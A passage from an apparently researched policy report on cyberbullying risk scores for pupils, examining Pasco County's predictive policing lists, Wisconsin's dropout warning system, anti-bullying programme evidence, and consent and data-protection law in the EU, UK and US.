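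The office told the newspaper that deputies used the list only to offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and clothes for needy children. It said the list was also meant to find pupils at risk of victimisation, truancy, self-harm and substance abuse. The reporters found none of those aims in the office's 82-page intelligence manual, which in five places described the search for likely criminals. The manual encouraged school officers to look for "the seeds of criminal activity" in what pupils told them. Managers praised one officer in his appraisal for filing nearly two dozen interview reports on at-risk children.

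Neither the children nor their parents knew about the list, and the schools superintendent said he had not known the district's data was being used this way. Because the children did not know, the newspaper could not establish how the list affected them. It did find that in the summer of 2011 officers made hundreds of home visits to at-risk children, offering support but also asking about local crimes and arresting some children for breaking curfew or probation. Lawyers also pointed to a likely feedback loop, because Black and disabled pupils in the county were already twice as likely as others to be suspended or referred to the police.

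Much of the worst documented treatment involved people on a second list, of "prolific offenders", which the office drew from criminal histories and social networks. About one in ten of them were teenagers. Deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on the list without suspecting a new crime. Robert Jones, whose son was on the list, said deputies came hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016, and arrested his son 16 times and Jones himself six times, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. Deputies also cited families for long grass, missing mailbox numbers and chickens in the yard. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes a deputy's internal email saying that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". The account is by the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented Jones and three other plaintiffs.

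The two programmes ended separately. ClickOrlando's *Florida sheriff, school board revise plan to access student data amid investigation* (2021) reported that in May 2021, during a federal investigation into the sharing of pupils' records, the sheriff and the school board agreed to end school officers' access to the data. One analyst on the schools' threat-assessment team kept access. Nocco said that his office had never relied on grades, attendance or discipline to judge any child a future criminal, which is hard to reconcile with the manual.

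Home checks fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022, and in January 2023 the office started a new programme for "focused offenders" that did not use scoring. Jones and the others had sued in 2021. In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in *Taylor v. Nocco* (2024) that the written policy was not unconstitutional on its face, and left a trial to decide what deputies had done in practice. The parties settled for $105,000 that December, just before the trial. Wilson describes the settlement as an admission that the programme broke the Constitution in three ways. The sheriff accepted that checks at the plaintiffs' homes had gone beyond what any visitor may do and had interfered with family life, and he promised not to revive the programme. But he denied liability, and his office told Reason, in *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to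 Settle Lawsuit* (2024), that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe". The settlement covered the home checks but not the school list. In a separate case, a Florida appeal court ruled that the office had unlawfully refused to release records about its programme, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought the case.

We can learn little about cyberbullying scores from the home checks, because a parent with an app cannot send deputies to anyone's house and a school counsellor would not want to. The school list is more relevant. The office described it as a way to find both victims and future offenders, and its ratings treated having been abused as a sign that a child might commit crimes. A cyberbullying profile that covers both roles could also come to count victimhood as a risk of offending, particularly if it is kept in the same database as grades and attendance and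 a police officer works in the school. The Pasco families also could not correct wrong entries, because nobody had told them the entries existed.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023, and researchers have studied it far more closely than the Pasco list. Each year the system estimated how likely every middle-school pupil was to finish high school on time. It used over 40 facts about the pupil and the school, including race, gender, family income, test scores, absences and discipline. Staff saw each pupil labelled green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high. Counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which pupils entering ninth grade, at about 14, needed attention first.

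*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened to them.

| Label | Share of pupils | Finished high school on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | About 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | Under 70% |

The system sorted pupils quite well, with an AUC of 0.80, higher than the 0.76 of Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's cyberbullying regression. Yet more than six in ten red labels were false alarms, given to pupils who finished on time. The table implies that only about half of the pupils who did not finish on time had a red label.

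In *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (The Markup, 2023), two Black pupils, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, wrote that the system was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about white ones. They had learned about it from an investigation by the reporter Todd Feathers, who had obtained an internal state analysis. In that analysis, the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils. Perdomo and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that the scores were more accurate for non-white pupils.

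Both findings can be true, for the same reason that both sides could be right about COMPAS. In 2019–20, over 94% of Wisconsin's white pupils finished school on time, compared with 75% of its Black pupils, so false alarms were more common among Black pupils. But when a white pupil and a non-white pupil had the same score, the white pupil was more likely to finish on time.

Among pupils whose real chance of finishing on time was 80%, the system predicted a chance of about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for non-white pupils. A school that started with the lowest predictions would therefore have helped white pupils before non-white pupils with the same real risk. So the system could stigmatise Black pupils more and also delay their help.

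Newton called the label "unmotivating" for pupils who were already struggling. *Beyond "Fairness"*, a 2021 paper on justice and AI in schools, goes further and treats dropout prediction as stigmatising however accurate it is. It argues this from the history of the word "dropout" and offers no measurements of pupils. Perdomo and colleagues did take measurements, comparing pupils just either side of the cutoff for a red label.

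The system gave a red label to pupils whose estimated chance of finishing on time, plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%. Pupils just above that cutoff got a yellow label but were practically the same as those just below it, so if the red label led to useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cutoff. Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system, the red label was associated with a 4.8 percentage point rise in on-time graduation. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the true effect could be zero. The yellow label was associated with a 2.2-point rise compared with the green, and that interval also included zero.

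The same figures are also relevant to labelling theory. If red labels had badly lowered teachers' expectations, pupils just below the line should have graduated less often than similar pupils just above it. A drop of more than 2 points looks unlikely. The figures don't cover pupils far below the line, effects on happiness or friendships, or what a label does to a child who knows about it. Townsend and Newton hadn't heard of the system until Feathers called them.

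One reason for the weak effect may be that a red label did not lead to any specific action. The state recommended that schools attend first to pupils with red labels but did not tell them what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. About a third of districts did not regularly log on. Elsewhere, two randomised trials of similar systems had modest results. In a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, persistent absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grades were unaffected. Perdomo and colleagues mention only the fall in absence as a benefit, while *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) also credits the trial with fewer failed courses. The second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

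Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% finished on time for the first model and 68% for the second. An intervention that raised the on-time rate by 5 percentage points could help either group about equally. The second method needs no file on any child, and it points to help that a school can give everyone, such as smaller classes. But it misses struggling pupils in good schools, who made up much of the 10% of pupils it passed over even though the first model put their chance of finishing on time below 90%.

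The state withdrew the scores from its dashboards on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it explored other tools. On-time graduation reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the state adopted the present measure in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Withdrawing the scores did not cause an obvious collapse in graduation, but many other things changed, so this does not show that the scores were useless.

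The main lesson from Wisconsin for cyberbullying is that predicting risk well does not ensure that pupils get effective help. The state's dropout model has a better AUC than most cyberbullying models, but over a decade of use it produced at best a small benefit, and nobody knows which help produced it. The case for scoring schools instead of pupils may not apply to cyberbullying. It holds in Wisconsin because rich and poor districts differ so much that five schools out of more than 500 account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Cyberbullying may be spread much more evenly, and the median correlation of 0.11 between a poor school climate and victimisation gives little reason to expect it to be concentrated in a few schools. States also record who graduates, whereas schools learn about most cyberbullying only if pupils report it.

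Townsend's own history points to a different gap. At 12, she was having panic attacks because of constant bullying at a mostly white school. Her parents visited the school repeatedly, so it did not need a model to identify her, but it did nothing and they took her out.

### Help for everyone, or for a few

Universal programmes give every pupil lessons about bullying and often involve parents and staff. In the umbrella review, Kasturiratna and colleagues found 11 meta-analyses of anti-cyberbullying programmes. All linked the programmes to less victimisation, with correlations from −0.14 to −0.04 and a median of −0.07.

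*Addressing cyberbullying in adolescents* (2025) reports larger effects from 30 studies, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.331 for victimisation and −0.454 for cyberbullying others. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. A correlation of −0.07 corresponds to a *g* of about −0.14, less than half the size of either effect.

The table shows what these figures would mean in a school of 1,000 where, without a programme, 150 pupils would be cyberbullied and 120 would cyberbully others. The calculation assumes that experiences of cyberbullying follow a bell curve and that a programme shifts the whole curve.

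| Estimate | Outcome | Without the programme | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 11 meta-analyses | Victims | 150 | 120 |
| *Addressing cyberbullying in adolescents* | Victims | 150 | 86 |
| *Addressing cyberbullying in adolescents* | Perpetrators | 120 | 52 |

The smaller effect is safer to plan with. The 2025 meta-analysis found larger effects in quasi-experimental studies, in which researchers did not assign schools or classes at random. Schools that volunteer for a programme may be keener or already improving, which could make the programme look more effective. Joshua Polanin and colleagues (2022) combined 50 studies and found an effect of −0.13 on victimisation, close to the umbrella review's median. In the 2025 analysis, programmes with more girls also did better, and longer programmes did more to reduce perpetration. Kasturiratna and colleagues note that the meta-analyses lacked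 long-term follow-up, so it is not known how many of the 30 pupils would still be better off two years later.

Targeted help would have to be very effective to protect as many pupils as the universal programme. Suppose the school instead gives extra help to its 200 highest-scoring pupils. With a model like Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's, about 72 of them would become victims without the help. If the help had the larger effect, −0.331, it would protect about 23 of them, compared with 30 pupils under the weaker universal programme. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the prevention paradox. A measure that helps everybody a little can prevent more cases than one that greatly helps the few at highest risk, because most cases occur among the many at ordinary risk. Targeted help reaches a fifth as many pupils, though, so it could still cost less per case prevented.

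One trial has come close to testing help based on a profile. Preventure, a programme designed to reduce drinking and drug use, selects adolescents who score high on one of four personality traits, such as impulsivity or sensitivity to anxiety, and gives them two group sessions suited to that trait. Erin Kelly and colleagues (2020) examined its effect on bullying among about 2,200 pupils in 26 Australian schools. They found no effect on bullying or victimisation overall. In a higher-risk subgroup, victimisation and emotional problems fell more in Preventure schools than in the other schools. That is encouraging for targeting, but subgroup results are more likely than overall results to be due to chance.

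KiVa, a Finnish programme, combines both kinds of help without predicting anything. All pupils have lessons, discussions and computer games that teach them how bystanders encourage or discourage a bully. Each school also has a team of at least three adults who handle the cases that come to light. They talk to the victim and then to the bullies, and later check whether the bullying has stopped. The class teacher also asks a few well-liked classmates to support the victim.

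In its first randomised trial, in 78 schools, KiVa reduced both bullying and victimisation after nine months. The effect was smaller when Finland extended the programme to most of its schools. Pupils in schools without KiVa then had about 1.2 times the odds of being victims, compared with those in KiVa schools. In a British trial in more than 110 primary schools, published in 2024, KiVa lowered the odds of victimisation by 13%. Anne Williford and colleagues (2013) studied cyberbullying among 18,412 Finnish pupils. Those in KiVa schools reported being cyberbullied less, but cyberbullying of others fell only among the younger pupils.

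Work on known cases seems to be effective. Claire Garandeau, Elisa Poskiparta and Christina Salmivalli (2014) studied 339 cases in 65 KiVa schools, and victims reported that the bullying had stopped in 78% of them. The study had no comparison group of victims who received no help, and some bullying stops by itself. Hannah Gaffney and colleagues (2021) compared the components of many anti-bullying programmes and found that those including work with victims had larger effects on perpetration. All this help is aimed at known cases, which is its strength, but its main weakness is that it misses children whom adults haven't noticed.

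### The victims who remain

Victims whom a programme fails to help can end up worse off. Garandeau and colleagues (2018) found that children who were still victims became more depressed and socially anxious in classes where the number of victims had fallen than in classes where it had not. In a Dutch trial of KiVa, Huitsing and colleagues (2019) similarly found that children who remained victims at KiVa schools had more symptoms of depression and lower self-esteem than those at the comparison schools. Researchers call this the healthy context paradox.

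This is probably because a boy who is one of five victims can blame the class and make friends with the other four. If he is the only one left, he is more likely to blame himself. Part of the difference may instead be that the remaining victims were worse off to begin with, since a programme probably fails most often with children in the deepest trouble. Either way, a school that has reduced bullying should expect the remaining victims to need more help than before.

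This is the best argument for giving children who are still being bullied individual attention alongside universal lessons. A school can look for these children with a short survey each term, followed by a private conversation with any pupil who asks for one. A model like the one Wen and colleagues built could then help, if it could predict early which victims are likely to remain victims.

### A trial that would settle it

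To learn whether a profile adds anything, researchers would have to start with schools that already do the rest well. Every school in the trial would teach KiVa's lessons or something like them and have a trained team for known cases. All pupils would fill in the same questionnaire, and researchers would compute a risk score for each of them but at first show it to nobody. They would then assign the schools by lot to one of three groups:

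- In the first, nothing is added.
- In the second, a counsellor spends a fixed number of extra hours on pupils who come forward or whom teachers name.
- In the third, a counsellor spends the same number of hours on the pupils with the highest scores.

Earlier studies lack a group like the second one. Without it, researchers would attribute the effects of the extra counselling to the score. If pupils in the third group fared no better than those in the second, schools could keep the counsellor without using the questionnaire.

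The researchers would have scores for all the schools, so they could also identify the pupils in the first two groups whom the score would have flagged. Comparing them with the flagged pupils in the third group would show how a flag affects a child who was never going to be a victim. The team should ask about distress, teasing over the counselling, whether parents had restricted the child's phone, and whether the child would tell an adult if something happened. It should also ask teachers how they rate the pupil. Staff in every school would need to respond promptly to any answers about suicidal thoughts.

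Such a trial is feasible. Suppose each school has 1,000 pupils, the counsellor sees 200 of them, and 36% of those 200 would otherwise become victims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, the trial would need about 24 schools in each group, assuming that pupils at the same school are slightly alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.02). That is 72 schools across the three groups, fewer than took part in the British trial of KiVa. Detecting a smaller improvement would take many more schools, as would getting a reliable result for gay or disabled pupils alone.

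The researchers should use classmates' reports as well as pupils' own to count victims. Pupils who have seen a counsellor may become more willing to report cyberbullying, which could make a risk score seem to increase it. The researchers should also report results separately for pupils who are victims at both the start and the end of the study, and follow all pupils for at least two years, because a child can remain labelled after the help ends.

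## Consent, privacy and the law

Before researchers ran such a trial or a school started using a score, a parent, the child, or the school on behalf of both would have to agree. Each has a good claim to decide, but none is a good choice to decide alone.

### The parent

Parents decide whether to use the BullyBlocker app. To set it up, a parent enters the child's Facebook login, using a password that the child shares or the parent already has. The design that Silva and colleagues describe has no step where the child agrees. The login also lets the app collect posts and comments by the child's friends, who have not agreed to this. Facebook's terms forbid users to share their passwords.

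Parents still have a strong claim to give consent. They are responsible for the child, they usually know her better than any other adult, and they will have to deal with whatever the score leads to. But a parent's interests can differ from the child's. BullyBlocker can reveal a daughter's sexual orientation to a father she has not told, and if he takes it badly, she suffers the consequences of something he agreed to.

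Abuse at home creates a similar conflict. In the umbrella review, an unfavourable home was one of the stronger risk factors for cyberbullying, so a well-designed questionnaire would probably ask about it. A father who hits his son has a reason to refuse the questionnaire or, if he allows it, to want to see the answers.

### The child

Researchers who study children usually ask for their assent, meaning the agreement of someone too young to give legal consent. American rules for federally supported research require a parent's permission and the assent of children who are able to give it. Failing to object does not count as assent. But these rules cover only research, so a school that scores its own pupils for its own purposes does not have to follow them.

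Children gradually become able to make such decisions. Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell (1982) gave hypothetical medical decisions to people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21, and found that the 14-year-olds reasoned about as well as the adults, while the 9-year-olds reasoned less well. Similarly, under English law, a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment once she understands enough about what it involves, as the House of Lords held in the Gillick case of 1985.

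A risk score is harder to explain than many medical treatments. A 13-year-old would need to know that the school will combine her answers into a prediction, that most flags are wrong, and who might read her result in two years. Some 13-year-olds could follow that if someone explained it carefully.

A pupil also has to be able to say no. If a teacher hands out a survey in form time and waits while everyone fills it in, a pupil who refuses draws attention to herself and may seem to have something to hide. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor after a school there used facial recognition to take the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had relied on consent, which the authority ruled invalid because pupils depend on their school.

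Agreeing to answer a survey is also different from agreeing to be given a risk score. If a girl writes that she sleeps badly and has few friends, and the school uses her answers to predict that she is likely to be cyberbullied, it creates new information about her that she did not provide and may not believe. The school should ask separately for consent to do this.

### The school

A school can protect pupils whose parents are the wrong people to ask, and it sees what happens among classmates. In England it also has a legal duty to safeguard its pupils. But a school also has its own interests. It may have paid for the software, and if a parent complains, a list of vulnerable pupils can help it show that it took bullying seriously.

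The school should decide only whether to offer a risk score, and the parent and the child should both have to agree before anyone computes it. England and Wales already have a similar rule for biometric data. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a school that wants to use an automated fingerprint system for lunch payments needs a parent's written consent, and it must leave out any pupil who objects, even if the parent has consented. A pupil who can refuse a fingerprint scan should also be able to refuse a prediction that her classmates will abuse her.

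The rule needs an exception for children who could be in danger if their parents were asked for consent. A counsellor who already has reason to worry about a boy's home can talk to him without a signed consent form or a risk score.

### Opting in and opting out

With active (opt-in) consent, a pupil takes part only if a parent returns a signed form. With passive (opt-out) consent, every pupil takes part unless a parent objects. Chao Liu and colleagues (2017) combined studies of adolescents' risky behaviour that used either method and found that active consent produced lower response rates and samples with less substance use.

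The effect on a risk score could be large. In the school of 1,000 pupils with 150 victims of cyberbullying, parents might return the form for half of the other pupils but for only 36% of the victims, perhaps because some victims come from more troubled homes. The school would then have data on 54 victims and 425 others. Its victimisation rate would appear to be 11% instead of 15%, and a model that would have flagged 104 of the 150 victims would flag about 37. A company that trained a model on such data would also learn less about the victims, who most need help, than about other pupils.

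Opt-out avoids most of this bias, but it counts parents who never saw the letter as having agreed. That may be acceptable for a short anonymous survey, because nobody can trace an answer to a child. A parent's silence is not enough for a score attached to a child's name, and a school would do better to chase the missing forms and accept the gaps in its data. If half the pupils have no score, the school still needs other ways of finding victims.

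### One school, several laws

To compare the laws, suppose that a state secondary school asks all its 11- to 16-year-olds to fill in a wellbeing survey under their own names. The questions cover mood, sleep, friends, home life, sexual orientation and past bullying. The school tells families in a letter that the answers will help it support its pupils. It then sends the answers to a company, which uses a model trained on surveys from other schools to give each pupil a cyberbullying risk score. Heads of year see the names of pupils who score above a threshold, offer them a meeting with the counsellor and decide whether to ring their parents.

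### The GDPR

In the EU, the main law for this school is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It explicitly covers profiling, which it defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health or behaviour.

The school needs a legal basis for the score. Consent is a weak one, for the reasons the Swedish authority gave. An opt-out letter would not count as consent, because the GDPR does not accept silence. A state school would more likely rely on its public task, if national law gives it one that covers this. Pupils could then object, and the school would have to stop unless it could show compelling reasons to continue. It would also have to explain why the score is compatible with "support", the purpose stated in its original letter. That word is vague, and few families would have taken it to mean a prediction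 by an outside company.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. The school may use such data only under one of a few exceptions, such as explicit consent or a national law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the people concerned. Answers about depression and sexual orientation clearly fall under these rules, but gender and age do not. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about officials who had to declare their partners' names, that the rules also cover data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation. So if the school removed the question about sexual orientation but the report still let a head of year work out that a boy was gay, the stricter rules would still apply.

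Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Offering a pupil a chat with a counsellor probably does not have such effects, but moving her to another class or telling her parents might. A head of year's involvement may not take a decision outside Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the result. So if heads of year ring the parents of everyone on the company's list, the company's score may be the decision.

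The GDPR has exceptions to Article 22's limits on automated decisions, but its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) say that such decisions should not concern children. Europe's data protection authorities do not read this as an absolute ban. In their guidelines on profiling, they advise organisations generally not to rely on the exceptions for children, but accept that an automated decision may sometimes be necessary to protect a child's welfare. Advocates of risk scores could cite this, but they would need evidence that the scores protect children. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025.

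Before it started, the school would also have to assess the risks to pupils in writing, because it would be using sensitive data to evaluate children. It would have to tell pupils about the score in language they understand, give them a copy if they asked, correct wrong answers, and keep nothing longer than it needed to.

The GDPR would exempt a father's private use of BullyBlocker at home, but not the app's maker. The maker would need its own legal basis for handling his daughter's data and would normally have to inform her. The GDPR sets the age of online consent at 16, which countries may lower to 13, but this rule applies to services offered directly to a child. It does not establish who should consent when a company offers an app to her father.

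### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and places few duties on most others. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably does not apply to BullyBlocker, whose makers set the weights by hand. It probably does apply to the company's trained model, though this is open to argument because the Commission's guidance of February 2025 excludes some uses of logistic regression, one of the most common methods for such scores.

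Three of the bans come close to covering cyberbullying scores. The first, on social scoring, covers systems that rate people over time on their behaviour or predicted characteristics, where the rating leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or takes place in an unrelated context. Inviting a pupil to see a counsellor is not unfavourable treatment, but keeping a "likely bully" off a school trip because of answers about his home life could be.

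The second ban is on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Many countries treat online threats and harassment as crimes, so a score for likely perpetrators comes close to what this ban covers, especially if the police use it. The Commission's guidance applies the ban mainly to the police and those acting for them, so a school that uses the score only for pastoral care is probably outside it. A list like the one in Pasco County would be much more likely to be banned.

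The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission links the ban to biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or of behaviour such as typing rhythm. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) use the same definition of emotion recognition and give voices and facial expressions as examples. On this reading, the ban does not cover a wellbeing model that uses a questionnaire to estimate whether a pupil is sad, because the answers contain no biometric data. A camera that looked for distressed faces in the corridor would collect such data. A company that also analysed how pupils typed their answers, to improve the model's score, could turn a lawful survey into a banned system.

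It is less clear whether the score is high-risk. The Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions and programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education that someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. None mentions bullying or welfare. The draft guidelines say that a system that watches hallways and the cafeteria and alerts staff to possible bullying falls outside the fourth use because it has nothing to do with tests. They add that it could still be high-risk if it identified people remotely from biometric data.

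That example does not settle the matter for a survey score, because the school might use the score for something else. The guidelines count assigning pupils to courses or to a subunit of a school as part of the first use. A score used to move flagged pupils to another class, or to place likely bullies in a separate programme, could therefore come under it. The third use includes software that sorts pupils with special educational needs into programmes and recommends how much support they need. This software may draw on behaviour, teachers' comments and psychological reports. A wellbeing score that decided who got extra support would be rather similar, although the Commission's example is about a pupil's education and the school's purpose is a pupil's safety.

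The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they do only a minor task, such as sorting files, but it denies the exemption to any system that profiles people. So if the school's score is on the list, it is high-risk, but profiling alone does not put it on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were out for consultation from May, and the Commission warns that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

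The Act covers police use more clearly. Its list of high-risk systems also includes those that the police, or others on their behalf, use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. If a police officer based in the school used the same survey score to find likely victims of online threats, the scoring system would be high-risk.

The high-risk rules for education were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

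| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including those on social scoring and on inferring emotions in schools |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses, including education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys |
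| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use |

The new ban on sexual images does not affect profiling, but it may do more against cyberbullying than any rule on risk scores, because it applies to the apps that pupils use to make fake nude pictures of classmates.

If a company lawfully sells the first copy of its score before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk rules until it changes the design significantly. A state school would normally be a public authority, so its system would have to comply by August 2030. A private school could use the old version indefinitely. This exemption gives companies a reason to sell early and then leave the model unchanged, even though the score needs regular correction.

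Once the rules apply, the maker of a high-risk score will have to manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and allow people to oversee it. The school will have to assign someone competent to oversee the system and tell pupils that it uses it. As a public body, it will also have to assess the effect on their rights. Companies can show compliance by following official European standards. The first one for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated that month).

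The 2026 regulation also removes one obstacle to checking for bias. A company that wants to know whether its score misses more gay victims than straight ones needs data on sexual orientation. Makers and users of AI systems may now process such data for this purpose if it is strictly necessary, even if the system is not high-risk. They must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The regulation does not require anyone outside the high-risk category to make the check.

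### The United Kingdom

A British school would follow the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. The 2018 act allows the use of sensitive data without consent to protect under-18s from physical, mental or emotional harm, if the school cannot reasonably get consent or if asking for it would undermine the protection. This suits a teacher who needs to record what a frightened pupil has said. It is harder to apply to the answers of 1,000 pupils, most of whom are in no danger and could be asked for consent.

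The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule on automated decisions. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more circumstances, as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond and let them ask for a human to review the decision. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, so they would still cover the wellbeing score.

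The Children's Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office issued in 2020, deals with profiling more directly. It applies to apps, games, social media and other online services that children are likely to use. Profiling must be off by default unless the service can show a compelling reason for it, taking account of the child's best interests, and the service must protect children from its harmful effects. The code treats some profiling as necessary for safeguarding. Under another of its standards, a service that lets parents monitor a child should give the child an obvious sign when this is happening. By that standard, BullyBlocker should have told the daughter. But the code may not cover an app that only parents open, which would leave the most closely monitored children without its protection.

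The code does not apply to the school, because a school is not an online service. It could apply to the company if pupils filled in the survey on the company's website and the company used their answers for its own purposes, such as improving its product. Even where the code does not apply, the school could follow its default of keeping profiling off, and compute no score until a pupil and a parent had turned profiling on.

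Scottish law presumes that a child of 12 is mature enough to exercise data protection rights. Elsewhere in the UK, this depends on the child's understanding, so a school asked for a 14-year-old's risk score would normally deal with her before her parents.

### The United States

American federal law has no general rule on profiling children. Three statutes cover parts of what the school does, and all three give rights mainly to parents.

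The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) restricts questions to pupils on eight sensitive subjects, including mental or psychological problems, sexual behaviour or attitudes, illegal or demeaning behaviour, and critical judgements of close family members. If a programme funded by the US Department of Education requires pupils to answer such questions, the school must first get a parent's written consent. For other surveys on these subjects, school districts that receive department funding must notify parents, let them see the questions and let them opt out. The wellbeing survey would therefore need written parental consent if it was compulsory and federally funded, but opt-out would be enough if it was voluntary. These rights pass from parents to pupils at 18. The consent rule covers any "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals such information. This wording might include a score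 computed from existing records, but that interpretation is not settled law.

Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a score that a school keeps in a pupil's name is an education record, so the school must let her parents inspect it within 45 days of a request. They can also ask the school to correct it. This right works better for a wrong fact, such as an incident that happened to another pupil, than for a judgement, and a school could argue that a prediction is a judgement. FERPA does not stop the school from creating the score. It restricts whom the school may share it with, but allows sharing with a company that works for the school under its direct control.

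FERPA therefore makes the conflict over sexuality worse. A counsellor's private notes, which nobody else sees, are exempt, but a file that lists the reasons for a flag is not. If sexual orientation is one of those reasons, a parent who asks for the file will find it there. State laws can go further. A 2022 Florida law requires schools to notify parents of a change in services or monitoring related to a pupil's mental or emotional health, unless a prudent person would expect telling them to lead to abuse or neglect. Offering counselling to a flagged pupil would probably trigger that duty. An American school that wants to protect pupils who are not out at home should leave sexual orientation out of any survey that records names.

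If the company collects the answers online from children under 13, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires it to get a parent's verifiable consent. The Federal Trade Commission has long allowed schools to give that consent for parents when the service is purely educational. It planned to include this in its revised rule but left it out of the final version, so the practice still rests on guidance. A cyberbullying score probably does not qualify, because its purpose is welfare, not teaching. The revised rule took effect in June 2025, and most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. It requires separate consent before a company discloses children's data to third parties for purposes that are not integral to the service, and it forbids keeping the data indefinitely. COPPA does not protect pupils aged 13 and over, who make up most of the school, and it does not cover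 information about a child that a parent enters into an app like BullyBlocker.

### The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every member state except the United States has ratified. The committee's General Comment No. 25, issued in 2021, explains how the convention applies online. Unlike the convention, the comment does not bind states, but courts and governments use it as a guide.

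The committee accepts that profiling may sometimes be justified if it is provided for by law, has a legitimate purpose, uses as little data as possible, is proportionate and is in the child's best interests. It asks states to ban profiling of children for commercial purposes. Surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or done without their knowledge, and they should be able to object to it, including at school. Adults should always consider the least intrusive means. Parents' monitoring should be proportionate and take account of the child's growing capacities.

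Under these principles, the school would have to tell every pupil about the score and let any of them refuse to be scored. It would also have to explain why it needed to score all 1,000 pupils, since first following up those with a known history of bullying seems to find nearly as many victims. The company could not use the answers to sell anything. A father who read all his 16-year-old's messages because of a score would be going too far, although he might reasonably monitor an 11-year-old more closely.

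### Safeguards in practice

These laws leave schools to work out most of the daily rules themselves. In *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) considered a similar problem in England, where some councils were using predictive software in their work with vulnerable families. They reviewed the literature, held a discussion with 31 people from the field and ran a workshop with ten family members who had been through the social care system.

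The review's first question is whether anyone should use the software at all. Unprepared staff, tight budgets or a history of treating some groups worse than others may rule it out, however well it is designed. Before buying risk scores, the school would therefore need to check how many free hours its counsellor has. What Works for Children's Social Care, which commissioned the review, also tested whether such predictions were accurate enough. It built 32 models with four local authorities, and none met the standard it had set in advance. On average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk.

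Leslie and colleagues also recommend that organisations involve the people affected, and seek their consent, when designing, buying and using these systems. A school could invite pupils and parents, including some who have dealt with bullying, to read the questions and the contract before it signs. The researchers want a national duty to use such systems responsibly, so that families do not depend on whether their own council chooses to do so. The case is at least as strong for schools, which are smaller and seldom have anyone on the staff who could question a company's claims.

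The school's most important rules follow from data protection law and the earlier evidence. The school should first state the purpose of the score in writing. If the purpose is to offer pupils a conversation, nobody should use the score for discipline, references, class placement or anything involving the police, and the company should not train other products on the pupils' answers. A clear contract and a yearly check would have made the misuse of pupils' records in Pasco County much less likely.

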